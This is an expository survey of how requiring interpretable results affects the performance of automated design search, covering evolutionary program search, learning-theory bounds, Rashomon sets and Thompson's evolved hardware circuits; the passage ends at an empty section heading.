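# Interpretability Constraints on Automated Design Search and Their Cost to Performance

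## Automated design search and the demand that people understand its results

Automated design search generates many candidate designs, scores each one, and uses the scores to choose what to try next. Engineers and scientists use it to find circuits, scheduling rules, formulas, neural networks and computer programs. A human designer usually has reasons for each part of a design, but a search is guided only by scores, so it can produce a design that works well and that nobody understands, including the person who ran the search. Some users therefore require a result that people can understand. This requirement excludes some designs, and the excluded ones may be better. How much performance is lost depends heavily on what "understand" means and on how the loss is measured.

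Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, traces the demand for interpretability, even in systems that score well, to a mismatch between the formal objective and what matters once a system is in use. Bacardit, Brownlee and colleagues (2022), in *The intersection of Evolutionary Computation and Explainable AI*, make a similar point about evolutionary search. An optimiser improves only the function it is given, and an explanation can reveal that the winning design exploits a loophole in the problem's definition. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, encountered such loopholes when they applied AlphaEvolve, a program search from Google DeepMind, to 67 mathematical problems. For instance, when the scoring code tested a condition such as positivity only at separate points, the search could find solutions that violated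 the condition between those points.

### One generation, worked through

The design space is the set of all designs that a given search can express. Fitness is the score by which the search ranks candidates. Suppose someone wants a formula that turns the inputs 1, 2 and 3 into 3, 6 and 11. The design space is every formula made of x, whole numbers, addition and multiplication, and the fitness is the total error over the three inputs, so lower is better. The search starts with four random formulas:

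- x + 3 gives 4, 5, 6, with an error of 7.
- 3·x gives 3, 6, 9, with an error of 2.
- x·x gives 1, 4, 9, with an error of 6.
- 5 gives 5, 5, 5, with an error of 9.

Selection keeps the best two, 3·x and x·x. Variation then makes new candidates from them. Mutation, a small random change, turns x·x into x·x + 1, with an error of 3. Crossover, which combines parts of two parents, replaces the x in 3·x with x·x, giving 3·x·x, with an error of 22. That completes one generation. In the next, selection keeps 3·x and x·x + 1, and mutation changes the 1 to a 2, giving x·x + 2, which is exact.

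The formula 3·x had the best score until then, but it was nearly a dead end because changing its 3 to another whole number, or adding a whole number to it, only makes it worse. The lower-scoring x·x + 1 was one step from the answer. Fitness does not measure evolvability, which is how readily small changes to a design lead to better designs. The result also depends on the evaluation budget, the number of candidates that a search is allowed to score. The search had scored six formulas before it could reach the exact one, so with a budget of six it would have returned 3·x.

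### Formulas, networks and programs

Genetic programming is evolutionary search over formulas or programs, usually stored as trees that can swap branches through crossover. Without controls on size, the trees tend to accumulate parts that add little to the score, a problem called bloat. *Evolutionary Computation and Explainable AI* (Zhou, Bacardit and colleagues, 2024) credits genetic programming with a long history of interpretable solutions, but a formula can still be hard to read. *EvoSpeak* (2025) gives the example of an evolved scheduling rule that divides an expression containing an exponential by one containing a logarithm, where four of the symbols each stand for another formula.

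Neural architecture search is automated search over the layers and connections of a neural network; ordinary training then sets the network's weights. The survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2018) describes a method by its search space, its strategy for exploring that space, and its way of estimating performance. Training every candidate in full takes a lot of computation, and the later survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2023) covers shortcuts for estimating performance, such as extrapolating a candidate's learning curve. A person may easily read the diagram of layers that the search produces and still have no idea what the trained weights compute.

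*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) defines an evolutionary coding agent as a system with a task and an executable scorer, a population of programs, one or more language models that alter or recombine the programs, and a procedure that selects which programs feed the next round. FunSearch changed a single function of up to 20 lines and used millions of model samples. Its successor, AlphaEvolve, changes files of up to hundreds of lines and needs thousands of samples. Google now sells AlphaEvolve to all its cloud customers, and Beyer's (2026) announcement promises "human-readable, optimized code".

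People can read every line of a program without understanding why it improved. Pelleriti and colleagues recorded 121 runs of 100 iterations each and found that the most common kind of edit was tuning numerical constants. On the mathematical tasks, the best program was typically a third longer than the starting one and had 1.7 times as many constants. On programming-contest problems, the size hardly changed, but some gains in the public score did not carry over to the hidden tests. Two of the four systems overfitted in this way on at least 30% of the problems.

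### What "interpretable" can mean

A design is interpretable if a person can understand how it works well enough to predict its behaviour and change it on purpose. People use the word for several properties that do not always occur together.

Small size is the easiest property to measure, because a computer can count symbols, but it guarantees little about whether people can predict a design's behaviour. For example, one short rule starts with a number x between 0 and 1 and repeatedly replaces it with 4x(1 − x). A schoolchild can carry out any one step, but two starting values that differ in the tenth decimal place usually lead to unrelated values after forty steps, so the rule's long-run behaviour is unpredictable in practice.

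A large model can still have separable parts. A decision tree with five thousand nodes may consist entirely of questions as plain as whether a patient's blood pressure is over 150, and a doctor can follow one patient's path through it without understanding the whole tree. Lipton calls a model simulatable if a person can step through the entire calculation in reasonable time, and decomposable if each part has an intuitive explanation. He argues that a deep tree can be less simulatable than a compact neural network. He also warns against trusting the parts too readily, because the weight that links vaccination to flu risk in a linear model can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or immunodeficiency.

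People may find no familiar concepts in a design even when they know what it does. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) announced a procedure that multiplies two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications of single numbers. Anyone can confirm by algebra that it returns the product. *ResearchEVO* (2026), which presents a competing system, asserts that no human can explain why the procedure's coefficients are optimal. However, the *AlphaEvolve* announcement claims only an improvement on Strassen's 1969 algorithm, not that 48 is the minimum. Still, a person can check that the coefficients work without recognising an idea in them.

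Researchers can test some of these properties on people. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) used a survey that measured simulatability with multiple-choice questions about a formula's output, and decomposability with questions about how the formula behaves as one variable moves within an interval.

A program can be checkable without being readable. In *The Price of an Explanation*, Duéñez-Guzmán, Dueñez and colleagues (2026) had a language model answer puzzles with programs instead of bare answers. Anyone can run such a program against known examples, whatever language it is in, even if no one can read it.

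A human-controllable design is one that people can inspect, correct, limit or switch off with foreseeable effect. The EU's AI Act distinguishes this control from understanding. The European Commission's *Article 14* text lists correct interpretation of a high-risk system's output separately from the power to override that output and from the stop button. ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a technical specification, covers observing a system's state and transferring control, and leaves open whether the controller is a human or another external agent.

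A heating controller built on an unreadable neural network is still easy to limit with a separate thermostat that cuts the power at 25 degrees. A ten-line trading rule may be readable but still out of anyone's control if it places a thousand orders before a person can react. Interpretability and control overlap most in correction, because repairing one fault without causing another requires knowing which part does what.

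### Where a constraint can enter

An interpretability constraint is any rule, penalty or human check that steers a search towards interpretable designs. There are four places to put one.

The person who sets up the search chooses its design language, meaning the building blocks and the rules for joining them, and can choose one that cannot express unreadable designs. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) does this for decision trees by capping their depth. Circuit researchers have described the same decision as a choice between free and constrained evolution. A restricted language can hurt one stage of a search and help another. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues compared a vocabulary of 91 purpose-built functions with ordinary Python. A language model wrote better first attempts in Python at every budget. Evolution then added 9.2 solved puzzles to the restricted programs and 6.1 to the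 Python ones, and the two nearly tied with two model calls per puzzle.

A designer can add a penalty for complexity to the score. In the earlier example, 3·x has three symbols and an error of 2, while x·x + 2 has five symbols and no error. If the score is the error plus half a point per symbol, and the lower score wins, the exact formula beats 3·x by 2.5 to 3.5. At one and a half points per symbol, 3·x wins by 6.5 to 7.5. The designer chooses the size of the penalty, and here that choice determines which formula wins.

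To avoid fixing the trade-off between error and length in advance, a search can treat them as separate objectives and return a Pareto front, the set of designs that can't be improved on one objective without getting worse on the other. Of four example formulas, three are on the front: 5, with one symbol and an error of 9; 3·x, with three symbols and a much lower error; and x·x + 2, with five symbols and no error. The fourth, x·x + 1, has five symbols and an error of 3, so it is off the front because 3·x is both shorter and more accurate. But the exact formula was derived from x·x + 1, so a search that kept only the front would have discarded its most useful intermediate step.

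A score can favour readable designs without measuring readability. In AlphaEvolve's usual "search mode", each evolved program is a heuristic that searches for a mathematical object. Georgiev and colleagues report that these programs are not easy to interpret, although mathematicians can study the objects the programs find. The team scored each program across many problem sizes when they wanted a general construction, and showed the system earlier solutions only for small sizes when they also wanted the program to be interpretable.

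**A person's choice during the search.** People can decide which candidates survive, which researchers call interactive evolution. Bacardit and colleagues connect it with preferences that are hard to write into a score, such as not wanting to work late on Fridays. People also steer the search by revising the task. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, describes experts who spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and scoring rules that would guide the system to valid solutions. The evaluation budget then includes human attention, which is probably its scarcest resource.

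Post-hoc interpretation means working out how a design functions after the search has produced it. *MadEvolve* (2026), a program search for cosmology, traces the best program's ancestry back to the starting program, so that a reader can attribute particular innovations to particular changes. It also generates a report on the result. *EvoSpeak* uses a language model to put evolved formulas into plain language. None of this lowers fitness, because it doesn't restrict the search. It becomes a constraint only if someone rejects designs that are hard to explain. Post-hoc interpretation does take labour and carries some risk of error. Zhou and colleagues caution that such explanations rarely capture a model's whole decision process and can distort it.

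### Three answers to "what did the constraint cost?"

Suppose an engineer runs two searches for a traffic-light program, one unrestricted and one limited to interpretable designs, and scores every program from 0 to 100. The numbers are all invented, and nobody would normally know those in the last column.

| Search | Best after 1,000 evaluations | After 10,000 | After 40,000 | Best that exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
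| Free | 70 | 90 | 94 | 96 |
| Constrained | 78 | 84 | 90 | 95 |

The optimum gap is the difference in score between the best design in the whole space and the best interpretable one. Here it is one point. It cannot be negative, because the interpretable designs are part of the whole space.

The fixed-budget gap is the free search's result minus the constrained search's result when both have the same evaluation budget. The gap is six points at 10,000 evaluations and minus eight at 1,000, where the constrained search does better. This can happen when a restriction removes many bad designs.

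The cost to match is the extra computation, parts or labour that a constrained search needs to equal the free one. The free search reaches 90 after 10,000 evaluations and the constrained search after 40,000, so matching takes 30,000 more. From the same two searches, one person could accurately report that interpretability barely lowers performance, and another that it quadruples the computation needed. If the target were 96, the constrained search could not reach it on any budget.

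Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues provide real figures of this kind, although they required a checkable program, not a readable one. They used the 120 evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver must infer from a few worked examples how to transform a grid of coloured cells. With one direct attempt per test grid, the language model Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 63.8 at 1.39 calls per puzzle. When it had to produce programs, it took 5.16 calls per puzzle to reach that score by evolving them and 9.9 by plain sampling. Matching the direct score therefore took roughly four to seven times as many calls.

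On a stricter count, direct answering solved 93 puzzles and the best program method solved 68. Direct answering used 16.7 calls per puzzle, more than any program method could use, so this gap does not compare the methods at a fixed budget. Still, more calls might not have closed it. Of the 93 puzzles, 28 were not solved by any method that used the restricted language, at any budget tried. For 27 of those 28, at least one run had already found a program that reproduced all the worked examples but failed on the test. Programs solved seven puzzles that direct answering did not.

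## What theory says about the cost of restricting a search

The optimum gap cannot be negative under any definition of "readable", because the readable designs are part of the whole space. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020) build their theory on this fact in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*. They leave interpretability undefined and assume only that someone has labelled each classifier in a set H as interpretable or not. They write H_I for the interpretable ones. The lowest error rate in H is then no higher than the lowest in H_I.

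The subset argument shows that the best design in a restricted search can't outperform the best in a free search, but not how large the gap is. It holds for any rule of exclusion, even a pointless one such as a ban on designs with an odd number of symbols. It also requires the free search to include every readable design, which many practical comparisons don't ensure. For example, a one-line program can correctly test whether any whole number is even, but no neural network with a fixed number of ordinary piecewise-linear units can do this for every whole number if it receives the number as a single input. The readable program therefore outperforms the best such network, which is consistent with the subset argument because the program isn't among the designs that the network search can express.

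Dziugaite and colleagues treat H as a set of written forms rather than behaviours, because the same classifier can be written in a clear form or an obscure one. The optimum gap is therefore zero if at least one of the best behaviours has a form that people can follow.

### A restricted search can win on a finite budget

Suppose a design space holds 10¹⁵ designs, and people can read only a million of them. A million of the unreadable designs score 100, five of the readable ones score 95, and all the rest score 90 or less. The optimum gap is therefore five points.

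If both searches draw designs at random, with repeats allowed, the chance that a search finds at least one good design in N draws is 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is the fraction of the designs it can draw that are good. When p is small, this is very close to 1 − e^(−pN). The value of p is five in a million for the restricted search and one in a billion for the free search.

| Random trials | Chance that the restricted search has found a 95 | Chance that the free search has found a 100 |
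|---|---|---|
| 100 thousand | 0.39 | 0.0001 |
| 1 million | 0.993 | 0.001 |
| 100 million | over 0.999 | 0.095 |
| 1 billion | over 0.999 | 0.63 |
| 10 billion | over 0.999 | over 0.999 |

After a million trials, the restricted search has almost certainly found a design that scores 95 and the free search has almost certainly found nothing above 90, so the fixed-budget gap is minus five points or lower. After ten billion trials, the gap is plus five. The free search becomes more likely than not to have found a 100 at about 690 million trials. An engineer who doesn't know that point can also mix the two searches, because a million trials on the readable designs would use only 0.01% of a ten-billion-trial budget.

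The restricted search wins early because the example assumes that high scores are about 5,000 times as common among readable designs as in the whole space. If the restriction instead kept a million designs picked at random from the 10¹⁵, the probability that any of them scored 95 or more would be only about 0.001. Compared with searching the whole space, searching only those million would gain nothing on a small budget and do worse on a large one. Which case a real restriction is closer to depends on whether the features that make a design readable also tend to make it work.

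### What random sampling leaves out

The example assumes that the engineer can draw readable designs directly, as a restricted design language allows. If the engineer instead draws from all designs and a reviewer rejects the unreadable ones, the engineer would have to draw about 10¹⁵ designs to get a million readable ones, because only one design in a billion is readable in this example. About a million of the rejected designs would score 100.

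Real searches also use the scores they have already collected. Whether an evolutionary search succeeds depends on which designs are a small change apart, as well as on how many are good. A restriction can remove the intermediate designs that connect a poor design to a good one, so imposing human design rules on a search raises worries about evolvability. A restriction can also shorten the path from a poor design to a good one if each small change in the restricted language does something useful.

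Language models don't sample a space evenly either. They learned from code that people wrote, so even their unrestricted attempts are probably mostly programs that look familiar. This may partly explain why, in the puzzle experiments of Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, a model's first attempts were better in ordinary Python than in a purpose-built vocabulary.

A restriction can make a search far harder even when the optimum gap is zero. Dziugaite and colleagues give an example from logic. Each case is a list of n yes-or-no facts, and the correct rule has the form "A or B or C", where each part requires particular facts to be true or false. For example, a bank might lend to anyone who has a job and no debts, or owns a house, or has a guarantor and a savings account. People can read such a rule easily. But no algorithm can reliably find a rule of this form in time that grows only polynomially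 with n, unless RP and NP, two classes of computational problem, are equal, which few computer scientists expect.

The problem becomes easy if the answer may take another form. Any "A or B or C" rule is equivalent to a list of conditions that must all hold, each of the form "u or v or w", with one fact from each part. There are at most (2n)³ such conditions, or 64,000 with 20 facts. A learner can start with all of them and strike out each one that some positive example violates. The finished rule may keep many of them, so it is much harder to read. The learner also needs more data, since the bound on the number of examples grows with n³ instead of n. The hardness result describes the worst case as n grows, and a good solver may still find the short rule on a particular problem with 20 facts.

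### Designs chosen on limited data

When a search scores designs on a sample of examples, the winning design's score is partly luck, so its true error is usually higher than its measured error. Restricting the search may reduce this gap, which would be a second advantage, unrelated to the number of trials.

Take one design, fixed in advance, and test it on n independent examples. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, puts the chance that its true error rate exceeds its measured rate by more than t at no more than e^(−2nt²). A search picks its winner after seeing the data, however, so a guarantee has to cover every design that it might have picked. There are at most 2^k designs with a description of k bits. The chance that any of them exceeds its measured error by more than t is therefore at most 2^k · e^(−2nt²). Setting this equal to an acceptable failure probability d,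 and solving for t, gives the Occam bound:

t = √((k ln 2 + ln(1/d)) / (2n))

With 1,000 examples and d = 0.05, t is about 0.14 for a 50-bit rule and 0.42 for a 500-bit rule. If the 50-bit rule errs on 10% of the examples, its true error is at most about 24%, with 95% confidence. For a 500-bit rule that errs on the same share, the limit is 52%, which is above the 50% error rate of random guessing on a yes-or-no question. Reducing t to 0.14 for the 500-bit rule would take about 9,300 examples.

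The bound limits the gap between measured and true error, but it doesn't prove that short designs are better. The rule "always answer yes" takes almost no bits to describe, so its measured error is a reliable guide to its true error, which may be 50%. The bound doesn't show that long designs are bad either, because a long design can do much better than its worst-case guarantee. Shortness matters only because it limits the number of possible designs. Any list of 2⁵⁰ designs would give the same figure, however long and complicated each one was, provided that someone fixed the list before seeing the data. If a search can check its results exactly, as with the matrix-multiplication procedure that anyone can verify by algebra, there is no gap between measured and true error.

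Dziugaite and colleagues combine this effect with the subset argument. They split a learned classifier's true error into approximation error, the error of the best classifier in the set, and estimation error, the extra error from picking a different one on limited data. A restriction can't lower approximation error, but it may lower estimation error. Suppose the best classifier in H has an error of 5%, and a learner with 500 examples picks one with an error of 15%. The best classifier in H_I has an error of 8%, and the learner picks one with an error of 11%. The restriction has added three points of approximation error and removed seven points of estimation error, so the true error falls by four points. With a million examples, both estimation errors might shrink to almost nothing, and the same restriction would raise the true error by about three points.

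The amount of data needed depends on the VC dimension of H, the largest number of examples that the classifiers in H can label in every possible way. When the examples far outnumber the VC dimension, estimation error is already small, so restricting H can reduce it only a little.

With less data, a gain is possible but not certain. The usual guarantee for a set with capacity C, a measure of its flexibility, shrinks in proportion to √(C/n), where n is the number of examples. If the set contains a nearly perfect classifier, the guarantee can shrink much faster, in proportion to C/n. Suppose H has a capacity of 100 and contains a nearly perfect classifier, while H_I has a capacity of 25 and does not. With 10,000 examples, and ignoring constants, the guarantee is 0.01 for H and 0.05 for H_I, so the smaller set has the worse guarantee.

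This analysis assumes that judgements of what is interpretable don't depend on the training examples. A reviewer who calls a rule clear because it neatly explains the training examples that produced it violates that assumption. Dziugaite and colleagues leave such judgements as an open problem.

### Rashomon sets and Rudin's hypothesis

*Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) points out that accuracy and interpretability trade off only when none of the accurate models is interpretable, so it matters how many accurate models there are. Leo Breiman noticed that a finite data set often admits many models of about equal accuracy. He called this the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four characters give conflicting accounts of the same crimes. The Rashomon set contains every model whose error is within some tolerance of the best model's error. In the example with 10¹⁵ designs, the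 Rashomon set has five readable members at a tolerance of five points and no readable members at a tolerance of four.

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, holds that the Rashomon set often contains an interpretable model, so people often don't need a black box. The intuition is that a large and varied set of good models probably includes some with whatever other property a user wants. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019) try to formalize this intuition in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*.

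One theorem applies to a complex class of models that contains a simpler class. If at least one simple model has a true error within γ of the best complex model's, the theorem puts the measured error of the best-fitting simple model close to the true error of the best complex one. For example, suppose the simple class contains 2⁵⁰ models, γ is 0.02, and the best complex model has a true error of 20%. With 1,000 examples, the best-fitting simple model has a measured error between about 6% and 26%, with 95% confidence. The lower limit comes from the same counting argument as the Occam bound.

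The theorem assumes the point in dispute, that a good simple model exists. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can check this assumption directly, because it concerns true error, so they look for other conditions that would make it hold. A large Rashomon set would be enough if the simple class were a random sample of the complex one, though they concede that nobody would really choose a simple class that way. With 100,000 complex models, 1% of them in the Rashomon set, a sample of 526 gives the guarantee with 99% probability. If only 0.1% are in the set, it takes a sample of 5,156.

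A more realistic version assumes that every model in the Rashomon set has a simple model near it, meaning one with similar outputs, and that the error changes only gradually as the outputs change. A large Rashomon set then contains many simple models. Either condition can fail. The simple models may all be far from the good ones, or a small change in outputs may cause a large change in the score. In design search, for example, a program that sorts all lists but one correctly behaves almost exactly like a correct program but scores zero on a pass-or-fail test.

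Semenova and colleagues also tested the idea on 38 public classification data sets. They trained five kinds of model on each, from logistic regression and single decision trees to random forests, and estimated the fraction of all depth-seven decision trees whose error was within five percentage points of the best model's. On the data sets where this fraction was largest, all five kinds of model performed within about five points of each other and did about as well on new data as on the training data. All five also did well on some data sets where the estimated fraction was small, so the converse did not hold.

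This is the basis for a rule of thumb in *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021). If many different algorithms perform about equally well, a simpler model of similar accuracy may exist. The test is easy to run, but it can mislead.

The fraction of good trees described as "large" in these experiments was about one in 10³⁹ or 10⁴⁰. A trillion random draws would almost certainly miss all of them, yet ordinary learning algorithms reached comparable accuracy on the same data. Random sampling is therefore a poor model of a search that uses its data.

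How the fraction of good trees changes is more informative than its size. When Semenova and colleagues widened the class step by step, from trees of depth one to trees of depth seven, the training error fell at first while the fraction held steady or grew. Then the error levelled off and the fraction dropped steeply. Every data set showed this pattern or one part of it. Once the error had levelled off, widening the class further improved accuracy very little and made good trees rarer. A restricted search has the best chance of outperforming an unrestricted one on a finite budget under these conditions.

 

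These results do not establish Rudin's hypothesis for designs in general. In the theorems, a "simple" model is one that belongs to a smaller class, but people may still be unable to follow it. The data sets were tables, most with 15 to 25 columns, and Semenova and colleagues warn that trees of depth seven may be a poor stand-in for other models on images. Five percentage points is also a generous tolerance. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison by Johansson and colleagues on 16 biopharmaceutical classification tasks, in which random forests beat the main transparent model by less than 5% in accuracy on average. A five-point tolerance would ignore that difference, even though it is the cost that people disagree about.

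In some design problems, a solution slightly worse than the best has little value. Strassen's method multiplies two 4×4 matrices with 49 multiplications, within about 2% of AlphaEvolve's 48, but only the 48 was a new result. A Rashomon set with a 2.1% tolerance would include both.

Even where a good simple model exists, it can be hard to find. Semenova and colleagues note that finding the best sparse model, such as a small decision tree or rule list, can be NP-hard. They suggest running the standard algorithms first to judge whether the harder search is likely to be worthwhile.

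### The price on a particular data set

Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues (2019), in *The Price of Interpretability*, choose a definition of interpretability and compute how much accuracy is lost by requiring it on a given data set. They observe that people read a model piece by piece, so they consider paths that start from a very simple model and reach the final one in small steps, such as changing one coefficient or adding one question to a decision tree. A path's interpretability loss is the sum of the errors of the models along it, with the error at step k multiplied by γ^k. A model's loss is the lowest loss of any path that reaches it, and a lower loss means a more interpretable model.

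Their toy example predicts a child's age from height and weight, both in standardised units. The best formula is 2.12 × height − 0.94 × weight, with a mean squared error of 0.25. If a reader sees the height term first, the intermediate model has an error of 1.13. Starting with weight gives 4.74, which is worse than the 2.04 of an empty model, because the formula then implies that heavier children are younger. A third path chooses the most accurate model available at each step. Its errors are 0.42 and then 0.39, so its first step is much better than either of the others, but its final model is worse.

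The choice of γ determines which path counts as more interpretable. With γ = 1, the height-first path has a loss of 1.38 and the step-by-step path has 0.81, but with γ = 10 the order reverses, with losses of 36.3 and 43.2. Bertsimas and colleagues prove more generally that as γ becomes very large, the most interpretable models are those with the fewest steps, which for a linear formula means the fewest coefficients. They also prove that as γ approaches zero, the measure favours paths whose earliest steps are as accurate as possible.

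They also prove that minimising the final error plus a multiple of the interpretability loss, over paths of every length, yields models on the Pareto front. Varying the multiple traces the trade-off between error and interpretability, although this can miss points where the front bends inwards. Another result limits the path lengths that need checking when γ is at least 1. The search can still require a lot of computation, so they offer a faster local search for problems with more than about ten features or ten steps.

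In an example using test scores from Californian schools, the first model used only the percentage of students who qualified for subsidised lunches. Its error was 0.122, against 0.095 for the best model. Four steps, which added district income, the percentage of English learners and spending per student, reduced the error to 0.097. Because the scores had unit variance, the remaining loss of accuracy was about 0.2 percentage points of explained variance. That loss is very small, but it was measured on one data set, with one class of models and one definition of interpretability. The theorems provide a way to calculate the loss but put no general limit on it.

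### How large a readable approximation must be

In *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024) study how complex a readable model must be to approximate any given yes-or-no classification, such as the output of a neural network. The readable models are decision trees whose questions come from a set of simple tests. A tree's complexity is its depth, the largest number of questions that must be answered to reach a verdict.

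Suppose a decision tree must determine whether a point lies inside a circle of radius 1. If the tests use only the point's horizontal position, no tree can classify all data correctly, because it cannot separate points that lie directly above one another. If the tests can use any straight line, a tree can approximate the circle as closely as desired, but no single depth is enough for all data. The closer the points lie to the circle's edge, the more lines the tree needs.

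If no points fall in a thin ring just outside the circle, however, a polygon can enclose the circle without leaving the ring, and each of its sides becomes one question. Eight sides are enough if the ring's width is one tenth of the circle's radius, and 23 are enough if it is one hundredth. These numbers don't depend on how the points are otherwise spread or on the accuracy required.

Bressan and colleagues prove that, for any set of tests with a finite VC dimension, every target falls into exactly one of three cases. Either trees built from those tests fail to approximate the target on some data distribution, or they can approximate it on every distribution but no depth limit based on accuracy alone holds for all of them, or one fixed depth is enough for every distribution and every level of accuracy. Restricting a search to trees can therefore leave an optimum gap that never closes, one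 that closes only if the trees may grow without limit, or one that a fixed depth can make arbitrarily small. Surprisingly, there is no intermediate case, such as a target whose trees must grow slowly as the required accuracy rises. The same three cases appear if circuit size replaces depth.

The proof of the fixed-depth case relies on voting. Suppose that, however the data are distributed, some tree of depth d beats a coin toss by at least a margin γ. Von Neumann's minimax theorem then implies that, for any finite set of points, some weighted mixture of these trees has a correct majority at every point. A limited number of trees from the mixture is enough to preserve that majority, and joining them end to end produces a single tree that computes the vote. Its depth is at most d times the number of trees joined, which does not depend on the data or the accuracy required.

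A tree of fixed depth can still be far too deep for a person to follow. Bressan and colleagues also derive a depth limit for any set of tests, (d/2γ²) · log(1/(2ε)), where ε is the error and trees of depth d beat a coin toss by a margin of γ. If trees of depth 3 achieve a margin of 0.1, the limit for a 1% error is several hundred questions. Much smaller trees may exist, but the theorem does not provide a way to find them, and Bressan and colleagues leave open how much data and computation finding them would take.

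## Evolved circuits with and without the rules of human design

Researchers can't tell from theory whether a particular restriction removes mostly good designs or mostly bad ones. They can test this directly in electronics, where engineers follow explicit rules that keep circuits understandable, by running an evolutionary search with and without those rules. Adrian Thompson and his colleagues at the University of Sussex did this in the 1990s. In their best-known experiments, they scored each candidate circuit on real hardware, so the search could use any physical effect that raised the score.

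### Why engineers use clocks and modules

The voltage in a transistor can take any value within a range, and it takes time to change. Digital designers ignore this and treat each transistor as a switch that is either on or off. As Thompson, Harvey and Husbands explain in *Unconstrained Evolution and Hard Consequences* (1995), this simplification is safe only if the designer keeps everything it leaves out from affecting the result.

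For example, suppose a gate outputs 1 only when both of its inputs are 1, and its inputs are a signal and the inverse of that signal. In theory, the output is always 0. On a chip, however, the inverter takes a few nanoseconds to respond, so when the signal rises from 0 to 1, both inputs are briefly 1 and the gate emits a short false pulse. In a circuit with a global clock, the parts read their inputs only when a regular signal ticks. If the ticks are far enough apart, the false pulse dies out before anything reads it. Without a clock, the pulse may pass through other gates, and its effect depends on the exact delay of each one.

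Modules serve the same purpose. A module interacts with the rest of the circuit through a few defined signals, so a person can design and check it separately. Thompson (1996) points out in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* that a designer who gave up such restrictions would have to consider coupled equations for every piece of metal, oxide and silicon at every stage. Evolution doesn't need the equations, because it selects variations only by their measured performance.

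### A robot controller with an optional clock

Thompson, Harvey and Husbands evolved a controller for a two-wheeled robot that had to avoid the walls of an empty 2.9 by 4.2 metre arena. Two fixed sonars, one pointing left and one pointing right, fired five times a second. A sonar's output went to 1 when it fired and returned to 0 at the first echo, so a longer pulse meant a more distant wall.

An engineer would normally use a timer to turn each sonar pulse into a binary number, a clocked central controller to compute the motor speeds, and a pulse-width modulator for each wheel to turn its speed into a train of motor pulses. Thompson and colleagues left out the timers and modulators. The sonar pulses went straight into a small logic circuit, whose two outputs drove the motors. Its four inputs were the two sonars and its own two outputs. A 32-bit memory stored the two output values for each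 of the 16 input combinations.

The search set those 32 bits, the clock speed, and whether each signal waited for a clock tick or passed straight through. Each of the 30 candidates in the population drove the real motors with the wheels spinning in the air, while a computer calculated where the robot would have gone and generated suitably noisy sonar echoes. Each candidate had four 30-second runs and was scored on the worst. The score rose when the robot was near the middle of the arena and fell when it stood still. After 35 generations the robot avoided the walls well, and the behaviour carried over to a real arena.

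Thompson and colleagues then ran the search with either every signal clocked or none. None of the three runs with every signal clocked produced a successful controller. The three runs with no signal clocked each produced a recognisable wall avoider, but a much worse one than the search had found when it could set clocking separately for each signal.

Three runs are too few to show that a fully clocked version can't work. If each run had a 50% chance of success, all three would fail one time in eight, and at 63% they would still all fail about one time in twenty. The paper reports these runs in a footnote, without scores.

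The comparison also kept the parts the same. Without timers, the fully clocked circuit could carry only a few bits from one tick to the next, so it had little means of measuring the length of an echo. A clocked controller with timers and pulse-width modulators would be ordinary engineering. So although the experiment found a large performance gap when the circuits had the same few parts, a clocked circuit may need only a handful more to avoid walls equally well.

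The runs in which a clock was optional also suggest that a search can do better with some human devices than with none. Evolution failed when every signal had to wait for a clock, but one of the good controllers used a clock that ticked nine times a second. Its motor outputs and one of its two feedback signals waited for the clock, while its sonar inputs and the other feedback signal did not. The sonar pulses were too short to drive the motors directly, so the clock probably helped by holding each output steady until the next tick.

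That controller was tiny, with 32 bits of memory, three one-bit flip-flops and a clock. Thompson and colleagues could draw all its states in a small diagram and convince themselves that the diagram fitted the robot's behaviour, but they thought it would have been very difficult to predict the behaviour from the diagram. The robot's movements and the echoes affected each other. Chance also played a part, because the next state depended on whether an echo pulse happened to be present when the clock ticked.

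### A circuit for distinguishing two tones

Thompson's next experiment removed the clock entirely. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one by producing a steady output of 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. He used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip on which software sets the function and connections of each logic cell. The search set the 1,800 configuration bits for a 10-by-10 corner of cells.

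The task would be trivial with a clock, or with a resistor and capacitor to time the input, but the search had neither. Each cell responds in under five nanoseconds, while the two waves repeat every 1,000,000 and 100,000 nanoseconds, so the cells had to produce an effect much slower than their own responses. Thompson recalls that many people thought this was impossible.

Each of the 50 candidates in the population received ten half-second bursts, five of each tone. Its score was essentially the difference between its average output voltages for the two tones. Earlier attempts, which recorded only whether the output was above or below a threshold, failed. Thompson stresses that the score must allow a path of very small improvements.

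No circuit in the first population could do any part of the task. By generation 220, the best one mostly copied its input to its output. By generation 1,400, its output was mostly high for one tone and mostly low for the other, with very strange waveforms in between. The last unwanted spikes disappeared around generation 4,100. The full run of 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

Thompson then fixed cells at constant values, one after another, and kept each change that left the performance intact. This left only 32 cells that he could not fix without making the circuit perform worse. Some of them had no connection through which they could affect the output. He suggested that they might influence their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

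He thought it reasonable to claim that a human designer would need significantly more silicon, though he conceded that such claims are "always open to attack from genius designers". He didn't repeat the search with a clock or build a conventional circuit for comparison. The result shows that the unrestricted space contains a very small solution, but not how much more silicon a design rule would have required. Most digital devices already contain a clock, so doing without one might save little in practice.

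### How far people could explain the circuit

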